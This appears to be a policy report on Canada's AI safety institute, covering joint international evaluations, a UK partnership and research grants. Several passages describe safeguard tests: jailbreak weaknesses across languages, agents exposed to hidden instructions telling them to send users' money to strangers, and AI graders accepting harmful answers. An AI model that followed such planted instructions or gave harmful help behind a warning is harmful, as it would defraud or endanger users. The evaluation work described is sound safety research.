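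The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement but did not become members. India is not a member either. The members supply the staff and computers for joint work. They meet about three times a year, often beside a large AI conference, which saves some travel. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), Canada hosted the third meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, where members settled priorities and governance. Members also lead research tracks. Canada and Australia jointly lead the one on synthetic content, which is AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

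In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (DSIT, 2025) attributes the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade press noticed that the new name omits "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

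Britain and America had both dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier that year, and a more technical title probably made it easier for the US to stay. The Network's publications have changed too. Since San Diego, they have mostly explained how to measure AI well, which they present as a way to build trust and encourage adoption. This focus applies equally to testing whether a model can do chemistry homework and testing whether it helps people make weapons.

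### What membership costs

CSIS warned that collaboration takes staff time and possibly money, but gave no figures. As a rough estimate, if an institute sends two people to three meetings a year, and each person spends two weeks per meeting including preparation and travel, the meetings take 12 person-weeks. If one person also spends a day a week on calls and drafts, that adds about nine, for a total of about 21 person-weeks a year.

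Joint tests add to the workload. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, members translated 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools into each language, then judged how two agents handled every task. If each translation and each judgment takes ten minutes, this comes to about 100 hours per language, or a little over five weeks of full-time work for two languages.

The total is about 26 weeks of staff time, more than half of one employee's working year. That is roughly 8% of a seven-person Canadian team's time, but less than 1% of the time of the UK institute's technical staff. At the Institute for Progress's rates, it costs about US$260,000. The estimate excludes running models, and a member that leads an exercise will spend far more.

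### Two models in ten languages

The US, the UK and Singapore led a pilot test in November 2024. It included results in Swahili and Yoruba, but its report names only the three leaders, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which traced each member's role in the Network's published tests.

The next exercise, which Singapore led in February 2025, is much better documented. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The members tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, using two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and up to 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Members translated the prompts into nine languages, producing more than 6,000 translations. Singapore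 ran the tests in those languages and English, and native speakers judged the answers. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems.

Human annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within about 10–15% of the English result. Defences against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

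The members did not disclose which model got which score, so a government choosing between the two models can't use the result. They ran the tests only once in each language for the main results. They described the exercise as a way to improve methods and treated the scores as indicative. That is fair, but it limits how anyone outside the Network can use the scores.

Evaluators often use another AI model to grade answers because reading thousands of them is slow. The most useful finding was that the AI grader disagreed with the human annotator more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Most often, they disagreed because the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

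The AI grader could make crude mistakes. In one French example, the prompt told a model to keep the password "Delta012" secret and then asked for it. The model replied that it could not reveal the password, but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012". The grader concluded that the model had kept the secret, even though the reply contained the password.

### What Canada added

Canadian researchers covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Cantonese is one of the ten languages most often spoken in Canadian homes, so the work was useful within Canada as well as internationally.

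Their Farsi test covered 248 prompts and two models, or 496 cases. In 21 of these, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not. When asked in English about a neighbour making unlicensed firearms, a model advised avoiding contact and telling the authorities, but in Farsi it advised talking to the neighbour. In another Farsi answer, a model refused to reveal defence secrets, then recommended sending such information through messaging apps like Telegram. The AI grader missed these details and accepted the answers.

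The grader also treated names differently. It objected to a ballad about a gunslinger with illegal ammunition when the hero had an Afghan name, but not to the English version, whose hero was called Caleb. One pair of poems is little evidence of how common such bias is, but an institute that uses an AI grader to compare languages should check for it. Otherwise, the institute may mistake the grader's bias for a difference between the models.

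In Cantonese, the models often failed in ways unrelated to safety. One replied entirely in English to half the prompts and entirely in Mandarin to 42%. In Telugu, more than three-quarters of one model's answers were in English, and others were gibberish. Annotators could mark gibberish as harmless, so a model could score well on safety by giving useless answers. Some questions also depended on local law. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, although the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

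The exercise cost little. The team translated prompts with Microsoft's translator inside Excel and corrected the translations by hand. Reading the 792 Farsi and Cantonese answers at five minutes each would take 66 hours. Its weakness is that only one person judged each language, and the researchers asked for a second opinion in future exercises.

The findings have had no visible effect on the two models. Vij and colleagues offer general lessons to developers but don't mention any developer that fixed anything. The exercise did change the Network's next test. Members added a second AI grader and kept the AI grades off the annotators' main worksheet so the grades wouldn't influence human judgments.

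### Testing agents

That next test dealt with AI agents, and the Network published it on 17 July 2025, during the Vancouver meeting. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and one on cybersecurity, led by the UK. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists Japan as a leader too.

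For the fraud and leaks strand, members gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but exposed the agent to hijacking, for example by hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group contained a trap, such as a list of tweets to post, one of which included a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not lose real money or leak real data.

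The agents passed an average of 46% and 23% of the tasks. These low pass rates partly reflect incompetence, because an agent failed a trap task if it could not operate its tools or if it refused a harmless request. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in an execution failure. A more capable agent might pass more of the trap tasks without being any more careful, or it might complete more of the malicious ones. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

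AI graders did worse here than they had with written answers. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and they were usually too lenient. When a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the graders classified the request as harmless. Errors of this size can ruin a result, because if the annotators passed 40 of 100 tasks and a lenient grader disagreed on 30, the grader could report a pass rate as high as 70%.

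In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks, then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Ten attempts at each task gave hardly more certainty than five, so a small institute could halve its computing bill by running five. This applies to an average over many tasks, and a single long simulation, like the UK institute's "The Last Ones", still needs many more runs.

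Another of their lessons is already outdated. Neither model gained much from a budget above one million tokens, but in its 2026 tests of newer models, the UK institute found large gains far beyond that. An institute that had made the 2025 finding a rule would have stopped its tests far too early.

### Running a test and contributing to one

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran theirs in the exercise on agents. Canada and Kenya are the only members with no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Kenyan researchers wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agents exercise, but Singapore ran them and scored them by its own methods.

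The records don't show whether Canada chose this role or had to accept it. Its researchers contributed translation, judgment and some of the cybersecurity analysis, all of which the exercises needed. But an institute that has only graded output from tests run by others may not be able to repeat the test when a new model appears. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Both models in the language exercise had open weights, so Canada could have run them without anyone's permission.

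Singapore gained much more. It ran the language exercise on Moonshot, its open-source testing software, and wrote the guide that the other countries' annotators followed. The test data are now available through Moonshot, which the Network's 2026 guide for evaluators mentions alongside the UK's Inspect. In GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, a Singaporean minister presents the joint report as part of her government's work on AI. Leading the tests therefore brought Singapore influence over methods and some prestige, but not early access to Anthropic's models.

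### Guides, agendas and reports

The Network's other products are documents. Canada and Australia published its research agenda on synthetic content in July 2025. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada reports the publication but does not report that any company, funder or ministry has used the agenda. The UK institute's account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul does not list synthetic content among the Network's current work. The agenda may still have helped Canada choose its own projects on deepfakes and on AI-generated evidence in court, but that would be a modest result for an international research track.

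In February 2026 the members published further guidance for evaluators. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out its eight points of agreement and five open questions. Most of the points of agreement are uncontroversial, such as having a clear objective and reporting uncertainty. The point that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures fits closely with what the joint tests had found.

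A full guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July under the Network's new initials. It explains how to choose an existing benchmark, get the best performance out of a model, run the test and find errors. It also recommends checking an automated grader against human judgments on a representative sample, which the Telugu and Farsi results amply support. The guide would help a new team avoid basic mistakes, but it leaves out safeguard testing, agents, building new tests and interpreting results, the parts a small institute would find hardest to work out alone.

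Three members also wrote short papers on the open questions. Singapore's paper covers testing a whole AI product instead of the model inside it. Canada's argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as successful jailbreaks. France's, the most useful for an institute with a small budget, advises evaluators to identify first whose decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then to start with a light test and go deeper only if that finds something. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises all three and says that the Network's next guidance will focus on agents.

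NIST, the US centre's parent agency, published the February list itself in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, which is some evidence that members value this work. The guide has been out for only five months, and whether it has changed how outside evaluators test is unknown.

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is better known than any of these documents. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. AI Evaluation (2026), a specialist newsletter, calls it an authoritative source. But the report grew out of the Bletchley summit, and CFG listed it among the UK institute's tasks before the Network first met. A small institute can use the report for free without joining the Network, so the report is a poor argument for membership.

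### Canada's agreement with the UK

Two governments can share things with each other that they would not share in a group of ten. The American and British institutes tested a model together before its release in 2024, and they were still publishing joint work in 2026. Canada's closest partner is the UK. The two countries first signed an agreement on the science of AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it in London on 13 October 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

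| Subject | Agreed | Only to be explored |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Better sharing, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | — |
| Technical work | Regular exchanges on model capabilities, new risks and test methods | Coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges |
| Standards | Work on compatible security standards and on priorities for later | — |
| Resilience | Sharing lessons on preparing each country for AI risks | — |

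The Five Eyes alliance links the intelligence services of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. It already has secure systems and vetted staff, so Canada would not have to build a new channel for sharing secret findings. If British testers learn that an unreleased model can break into company networks, an early warning could help Canada more than any test it could run itself on C$4.6 million a year.

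But the announcement contains no budget, deadline or number of staff. It does not guarantee Canada access to any model, or specify whether the UK can pass on what a developer has told it in confidence. The arrangement's usefulness may depend on developers' consent. It may also depend on Washington's, because the UK can't share findings about a model that American restrictions prevent it from accessing, as they did in September.

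The two items left for exploration are the most likely to build Canada's capacity. A Canadian who spent six months on a British testing team would come home knowing how to contain a dangerous model and read its transcripts. At the Institute for Progress's rates, the posting would cost about US$230,000, slightly less than the estimate above for a year of Network membership. It would also take one person out of a very small team, and that person might stay in the UK. A coordinated evaluation carries less risk. For example, Canada could write and run the Farsi part of a British safeguard test while the UK handled the English part and dealt with the developer.

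### Whether networking is the best use of a small budget

The case for networking starts with shared fixed costs. If *m* institutes split a test that costs *F* to build, and each spends *k* on coordination, each pays:

*F*/*m* + *k*

This is cheaper than working alone as long as *k* is less than *F*(1 − 1/*m*). If ten members split the cost of a US$950,000 simulation, each pays US$95,000 and saves money as long as its coordination costs are below US$855,000. Membership ordinarily costs much less than that.

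Sharing a test saves resources only if the institute needs the test and would otherwise have built it. Canada would probably not have built a ten-language safety benchmark on its own. It gained access to one, but the benchmark covered models that were already behind the frontier, and the results were anonymous. Sharing is also worth less when larger partners publish their tools anyway. Anyone can use Inspect and Moonshot, for example, without taking part in the network.

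The Network has produced little for a group of ten governments. Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after July 2025, although models have become far more capable since then. Members may have tested models together in private. If they haven't, the Network has stopped joint testing, which is its clearest justification.

American support is uneven as well. The US did not take part in the exercise on agents, although the cybersecurity strand used the US centre's version of one benchmark. The US has since helped to publish common practices, and the Network's guide draws heavily on an earlier NIST guide. Judging by the September restrictions, though, the US is much more willing to share methods, particularly its own, than models.

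CSIS was already worried in 2024 that the G7, the United Nations, the OECD and several other bodies were competing for the time of the same few government experts. Canada's calendar has since become fuller. Its AI minister convened like-minded colleagues to discuss AI safety on 18 September 2026, its prime minister signed a call for control of frontier models at the United Nations three days later, and the renewal with Britain followed on 13 October. The UK plans to make AI central to its G20 presidency next year. Ministers and diplomats can handle much of this work, but they will want briefings, and writing them can take a lot of a seven-person technical team's time.

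Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, objects more fundamentally. The US and China build the leading models, and he argues that other countries, which he calls middle powers, can't do much to change how those models develop. A developer that finds a foreign law too annoying can ask the US government for help, and the United Nations has no real power to impose what a major power rejects. Campaigns for global rules also take up scarce experts' time and make safety advocates look indifferent to their own countries. He would rather advocates help governments defend against misuse, protect their economies and plan for a world in which others control the technology.

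Leicht's argument is about campaigners who want laws and treaties, so it doesn't apply directly to institutes that share test methods. The UK is a partial counterexample, because its institute has no legal powers, yet OpenAI and Anthropic changed their safeguards after British and American testers reported weaknesses. But the UK did this with far more money than Canada has. CFG reports that some AI companies said they had chosen to work with the UK institute because it did the best work, not because it belonged to a network.

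His point about scarce experts is the one a small institute should take most seriously. It suggests judging joint work by how much it helps people at home, and some of Canada's joint work does well by that measure. Testing in Cantonese can protect Canadians who speak it, and a British warning about a new hacking tool can reach Canadian banks. Another declaration on frontier models would probably have no such benefit.

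A few joint projects may therefore be the best use of a small budget, but networking in general is not. Canada could limit its Network membership to about half of one person's time, send one delegate where it now might send two, and leave the declarations to diplomats. Its first priority with the UK should be to replace the intention to explore coordinated evaluations with a dated plan for one test. Canadians should run the models themselves in that test, so that they can repeat it on the next model without waiting for the UK or Singapore.

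## Funding outside researchers

CIFAR's share of the Canadian institute's original C$50 million is C$27 million (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, a CIFAR article). The money funds researchers, mostly at universities.

An institute can use a grant to start a project for a fraction of the cost of hiring a team, but it may be paying for work that would have happened anyway.

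### From a question to a grant

Someone first has to choose the research questions. CIFAR's programme took its first topics from the International AI Safety Report, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). Its co-directors, the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot and the health law scholar Catherine Régis, decided to start with known and emerging risks such as deepfakes, privacy and bias. At least at first, they set aside the possibility that AI much more intelligent than people could threaten human survival.

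A research council of eleven, including the co-directors, advises the programme. CIFAR recruited members to meet monthly by video in return for a small annual honorarium. If each member gives one day a month, the council contributes 132 days a year, more than half of one person's working time, and the institute pays for very little of it.

The next step is a call for proposals, such as CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), for the second round of its small grants. Applicants had six weeks to write up to seven pages, and the lead researcher had to be a social scientist or humanities scholar at a Canadian university. The council and outside experts scored proposals on potential impact on society (35%), originality and significance (25%), the applicants' research record (15%), feasibility (15%) and mixing disciplines (10%).

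The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund awards £50,000 to £200,000 for research on problems such as cyberattacks and misuse. According to the institute's *Grants* page, applicants first send an expression of interest and hear back in two to four weeks. Those who pass spend about two weeks improving a full application with one of the institute's researchers, then get a decision within four weeks. This help probably produces better proposals, but a technical team of seven could offer it to only a handful of applicants.

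Private funders can be faster still. The Astralis Foundation offers about US$10 million through its funding call *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. The initial application should take under an hour, and the foundation promises a final decision within eight weeks.

| Programme | Start of the wait | End of the wait | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR's first small grants | Deadline, 27 February 2025 | Announcement, 4 June 2025 | 14 weeks |
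| CIFAR's second small grants | Deadline, 14 November 2025 | Announcement, 28 March 2026 | 19 weeks |
| UK Challenge Fund | Expression of interest | Decision (planned) | 8–10 weeks |
| Astralis Foundation | Application | Decision (planned) | Up to 8 weeks |

The comparison is a little unfair to CIFAR, because funders often tell applicants their decisions before announcing them publicly, and CIFAR expected to decide its second round in January. Still, nearly six months passed between the opening of that call and the announcement. If the research then takes a year, the results arrive about 18 months after someone chose the questions. If the UK institute's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time still holds, models will by then manage hacking tasks about 14 times as long as they could at the start. Grants are therefore a poor way to find out what the newest model can do, but they suit questions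 that will still matter after several more models have come out.

Successful applicants also need computing and models to study. CIFAR's second round allowed each project up to C$70,000 a year, of which at most 20%, or C$14,000, could go on computing. That is enough for a few runs of an expensive benchmark. In the webinar Lowey reported on, Papernot said that even the federal government's C$2 billion for computing was "just keeping us afloat".

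Some AI companies help by giving researchers credits for their services. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to US$50,000 in credits for work on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026), about as much as one CIFAR grant provides in a year. Anthropic is giving $10 million in credits to Canadian universities, AI institutes and other institutions, according to Nichols's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research* (2026). But credits normally provide only the access any customer gets, and researchers who depend on them have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

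### Twenty-four Canadian projects

CIFAR had announced 24 projects by the end of March 2026. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes the first ten, each of which could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. CIFAR announced the two larger Solution Networks in November, then four projects under a British-led fund called the Alignment Project, and finally the second round of Catalyst Grants.

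| Programme | Announced | Projects | Money for each | Mainly about general models | Mainly about particular uses or social harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grants, first round | June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 for one year | 4 | 6 |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 over two years | 0 | 2 |
| Alignment Project | February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 for one year, perhaps a second | 4 | 0 |
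| Catalyst Grants, second round | March 2026 | 8 | Up to C$140,000 over two years | 2 | 6 |

The 2025 awards add up to C$2.4 million. The two 2026 rounds bring the total to about C$4.5 million, a sixth of CIFAR's C$27 million. By then, more than a quarter of the institute's first five years had passed. New programmes usually start slowly, and some of the money must pay for administration and other activities, but leaving so much of the grant money unspent is odd if AI safety is as urgent as the government says.

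The first round funded varied projects. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist in Toronto, is designing a safety system for automated laboratories, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box. In Montréal, Gauthier Gidel is looking for faster ways to find prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Sheila McIlraith wants to extract formal rules for AI agents from documents such as training manuals.

*CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes the second round of funding, which went to social scientists and humanities scholars, often working with computer scientists. One team will survey voters repeatedly to learn whether people become easier to persuade as they get used to a chatbot. Another will study whether a medical chatbot's displays of empathy make people trust it when they shouldn't. A third will combine the Haudenosaunee Great Law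 of Peace with the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources to design a way for Indigenous communities to oversee AI.

### Frontier models or harms closer to home

The last two columns of the table are a rough classification based on CIFAR's descriptions, and a few projects could go in either column. On this count, 10 of the 24 are mainly about how general models and agents behave, and 14 are about particular uses or wider social harms. None of the descriptions mentions access to unreleased models or AI's ability to help with hacking or biological weapons, which are the dangers that the British and American institutes test for most.

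The argument for studying general models is that a fault in one affects every product built on it, and that the worst possible harms are very large. A modest grant might support work like that of Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, who is looking for ways to measure failures so rare that ordinary testing never finds them (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

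Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and an evaluator runs *n* independent tests without a single failure. The highest failure rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, comes from:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, an evaluator needs about three million tests without a failure. If a person takes five minutes to check each answer, the checking takes 250,000 hours. A rate of one in a million would still mean ten failures a day for a chatbot with ten million conversations a day. A better statistical method could help every institute that tests models, and it wouldn't become outdated when the next model came out.

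Grants are less suited to many other questions about frontier models, because university researchers rarely see unreleased models and compete with companies that can spend far more on computing. These researchers may find it easier to study and address harms that already exist outside the laboratory.

The courts project has the best case of this kind. Forging a video no longer takes much time or money, and many people in family or small claims court can't afford an expert to examine one. Maura Grossman, who directs the project with Ebrahim Bagheri, says "Somebody can go to jail or not go to jail" depending on whether a video is real (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). They plan to build a free, open-source tool for judges, clerks and people without lawyers. An AI company has little reason to build one for Canadian courts.

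The tool could also do harm by flagging genuine exhibits. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 exhibits are fake, and the tool catches 70% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine exhibits. It would flag 7 fakes and about 50 genuine exhibits, so about seven of every eight flagged exhibits would be genuine. Grossman wants the tool to identify cases where its result is uncertain, which would help, but courts would also need instructions never to treat a flag as proof.

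The other network studies Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Models trained on standard English often misclassify it as toxic, so automated moderation can unfairly censor its speakers. The team is making the first bias and safety benchmarks for Pidgin, which developers anywhere will be able to use. The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which funds research in poorer countries, is paying part of the cost. This seems to fit its role, since most of the people who would benefit live in West Africa. Blessing Ogbuokiri, one of the directors, also expects the work to help immigrant and Indigenous communities in Canada who speak other varieties of English, though someone would have to adapt the benchmarks.

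This mix seems defensible on Canada's budget, but I would move some of the money from broad social questions to methods that testers need. A C$100,000 grant for a better statistical test could save a government team much more than that.

### What the Canadian grants have produced

CIFAR's review of 2025 leads with 55 experts, 12 projects and C$2.4 million. These figures measure effort and spending but don't show whether AI became safer.

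The clearest sign of progress comes from CIPHER, a first-round project that combines AI and human judgment to detect foreign disinformation campaigns. Amii reports that it has attracted early-stage investment and is turning from a research project into a platform for Canadian institutions. Investors evidently expect people to use it. That is more than most research grants achieve after about a year, but it doesn't show that CIPHER has helped stop a disinformation campaign.

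The review also highlights the Vector Institute's study of 11 leading models and Mila's AI Safety Studio, which works on the risks of companion chatbots. Neither is among the 12 projects in CIFAR's grant announcements, so they can't count as results of those grants.

It is too early to call the lack of results a failure. The first one-year grants ended only around mid-2026, and the Solution Networks run until late 2027. Second-round recipients must report to CIFAR after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing. If CIFAR published these reports, including those on failed projects, outsiders could start to judge the programme.

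### British grants and the Alignment Project

The UK institute's first grant scheme funded 20 projects on "systemic" safety, which concerns the risks that arise when hospitals, banks or power grids depend on AI. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, puts the total at about £4 million. The true total may be lower, because that figure would mean every project got the maximum of £200,000.

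The UK institute launched the much larger Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control and making them do what people intend. The first round offered £50,000 to £1 million per project, sometimes with computing resources and advice from the institute's alignment researchers.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team. They helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final assessment. Sixty projects, about 7% of applications, received funding.

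The fund grew from over £15 million to £27 million as new partners joined. Business Today (2026) reports that OpenAI gave US$7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funders and the Australian institute.

Company money is less worrying here than it would be for testing, since the grants don't pay anyone to judge a particular product. It could still draw researchers towards questions that companies like. OpenAI might also have given the same money to alignment researchers through another fund, so the UK institute can't take credit for all of the growth.

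The programme seems to have added a lot to a small field. It began with about US$20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, had spent about US$12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before.

In one funded project, two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember or forget. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. In a third, LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a system it calls Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

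These are plans, and most of the grants are less than a year old. The Alignment Project's measurable achievement so far is finding and funding 60 teams.

### What Canada got for C$1 million

Canada joined the Alignment Project at the start. The Government of Canada (2025) announced that its institute would contribute C$1 million through CIFAR to a fund then worth C$29 million. That was about 3% of the fund at the time and is about 2% now that the fund has grown.

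In return, Canada got a review process that it could hardly have run alone. If one reader spent half an hour on each of 800 applications, and three experts each spent four hours on each of the 101 full proposals, the review would take about 1,600 hours, or nearly a year of one person's work. That is too much time to spend giving away C$1 million, but it is reasonable for £27 million.

Pooling also helps with conflicts of interest, which are hard to avoid in a small country. CIFAR's research council includes people from Mila, Amii and the Vector Institute, whose researchers win many of CIFAR's grants. An international panel can draw on more outsiders, but conflicts can still arise. Bengio sat on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and LawZero received one of the project's grants. He may have had no part in that decision, since reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the proposals.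 Publishing who stepped aside from which decisions would settle the question with little effort.

Canada kept more control over its money than a partner with a 2% share might expect. CIFAR funded four projects, all led from Canadian universities, at C$165,000 each for the first year, or C$660,000 in total. The remaining C$340,000 would be enough to extend two of them for a second year.

It has much less control over what the fund does next, because the UK AI Security Institute set the research questions and decides whether there will be another round. The UK institute's *Our priority research areas* told researchers to expect applications to reopen in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project*, also from the UK institute, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. A Canadian team that spent the spring preparing a proposal would have to look elsewhere, and CIFAR couldn't replace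 a fund of that size.

Canada still got a good deal for its C$1 million. It risked under 4% of CIFAR's budget and got four reviewed projects on alignment, a subject on which its own rounds had funded little work.

### Grants compared with employees

One employee costs as much per year as six first-round Catalyst Grants, at the Institute for Progress's rate of US$454,000 (C$630,000). CIFAR's 2025 awards together cost less than employing four people for a year. The average Alignment Project grant is much larger, at about £450,000 (US$600,000), and would pay for one employee for about 16 months.

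The size of a small grant is a misleading guide to the cost of the research, because others pay most of it. CIFAR's C$2.4 million works out at about C$44,000 for each of the 55 experts, some of it spread over two years. The universities pay the professors' salaries, and the institute buys a student or postdoctoral researcher and a small part of a professor's attention.

A grant to a professor and their students can be excellent value if the professor then gives more time to AI safety than the grant covers. Some of the students may also stay in the field, and a team of seven badly needs recruits. But neither grants nor contracts with outside evaluators can replace the institute's first few employees.

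### New work or a new label

Projects that would have gone ahead anyway make a grant programme more expensive than it looks. If each grant costs *g*, and a share *r* of the projects would have happened without it, then:

cost per additional project = *g* / (1 − *r*)

If each grant is C$100,000 and half of the projects would have gone ahead without funding, each additional project costs C$200,000. If five out of six would have gone ahead, each additional project costs C$600,000, nearly as much as an employee.

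There is reason to suspect that *r* was high in CIFAR's first round. All ten teams included a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a post that already comes with research money. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) promised that the programme would further work that Canadian experts had already started. CIFAR wanted to begin quickly, so existing experts were the obvious people to ask, and a grant can speed up or enlarge an existing project. But a professor who has worked for years on privacy or misinformation can describe the next paper as AI safety and change very little about the research.

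The second round appears to spread funding more widely. Six of its eight teams list no Chair, and the rules required a lead researcher from fields that have done less work on advanced AI. Some researchers still hold more than one role. Bagheri has a first-round grant and co-directs the courts network, and Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto belongs to both an Alignment Project team and a second-round team.

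The effect of Bengio's grant is the hardest to isolate. His C$100,000 Catalyst Grant is meant to lead to a guardrail that monitors AI agents, and LawZero has an Alignment Project grant for its closely related Scientist AI. *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Canadian government announced C$150 million for LawZero and Germany added €100 million. The federal investment is 1,500 times as large as the Catalyst Grant and three times the Canadian institute's original budget. If Scientist AI succeeds, all these funders will be able to claim some credit, but nobody will be able to tell whether the first C$100,000 mattered. It may have paid for an early experiment that convinced later funders, but a researcher as famous as Bengio could probably have found C$100,000 elsewhere.

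In its second round, CIFAR did not score applications on additionality, but the UK's Challenge Fund asks for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The UK's rule is better, although every applicant has a reason to claim to meet it.

### Better tracking

Rejected applicants could provide much better evidence. The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, and the UK institute could roughly estimate *r* by asking those teams a year later what they had done. The estimate would probably be too low, because the winning proposals were presumably stronger and would have found other money more easily. Comparing the weakest winners with the strongest losers would reduce this bias. Eight Catalyst projects are too few for such a comparison, but Canada, the UK and Australia could combine their records.

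Tracking the results is harder. Papers are easy to count, and so are trained researchers if someone checks where they work two years later. But a funder usually can't see how the research affected a deployed AI system. A developer may use an idea from a paper without mentioning it, or may have had the same idea already. A funder could at least ask each team to name the intended users of its work, then ask them whether they used it and what they would have done otherwise. At two days per project per year, following all 24 Canadian projects would take 48 days a year, less than a quarter of one employee's time.

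It would be easier still if users belonged to the project from the beginning. An earlier CIFAR call for Solution Networks on other subjects required at least one member from the place where people would use the result. The Pidgin team has three members at Nigerian universities. All six listed members of the courts team are academics, so adding a judge or court clerk would be an obvious improvement.

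The Canadian institute could also use the research itself. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports that the second C$50 million is for emerging risks, technical research and open evaluations of models. The government could reserve some of the research money for problems its own testers choose, such as measuring rare failures or checking how well an AI grader works in Farsi. Within a year or two, the testers would know whether they were using the results.

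## Standards and technical guidance

An institute that knows how to test a model can publish its methods for others to use. Writing guidance takes hardly any computing power and doesn't require access to AI companies' unreleased models. Hospitals, ministries and testing firms in any country can use the same document. But they are free to ignore it, and the institute rarely finds out whether they have.

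### From advice to law

People use "standards" for several kinds of document, which differ in who writes them and what happens to anyone who ignores them. An institute's own guidance is advice that its staff write and publish. A voluntary framework is broader and gives an organisation a way to manage all its AI risks. The best known is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST can revise it at any time, so politicians can also easily get it changed. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. In March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised version as future work.

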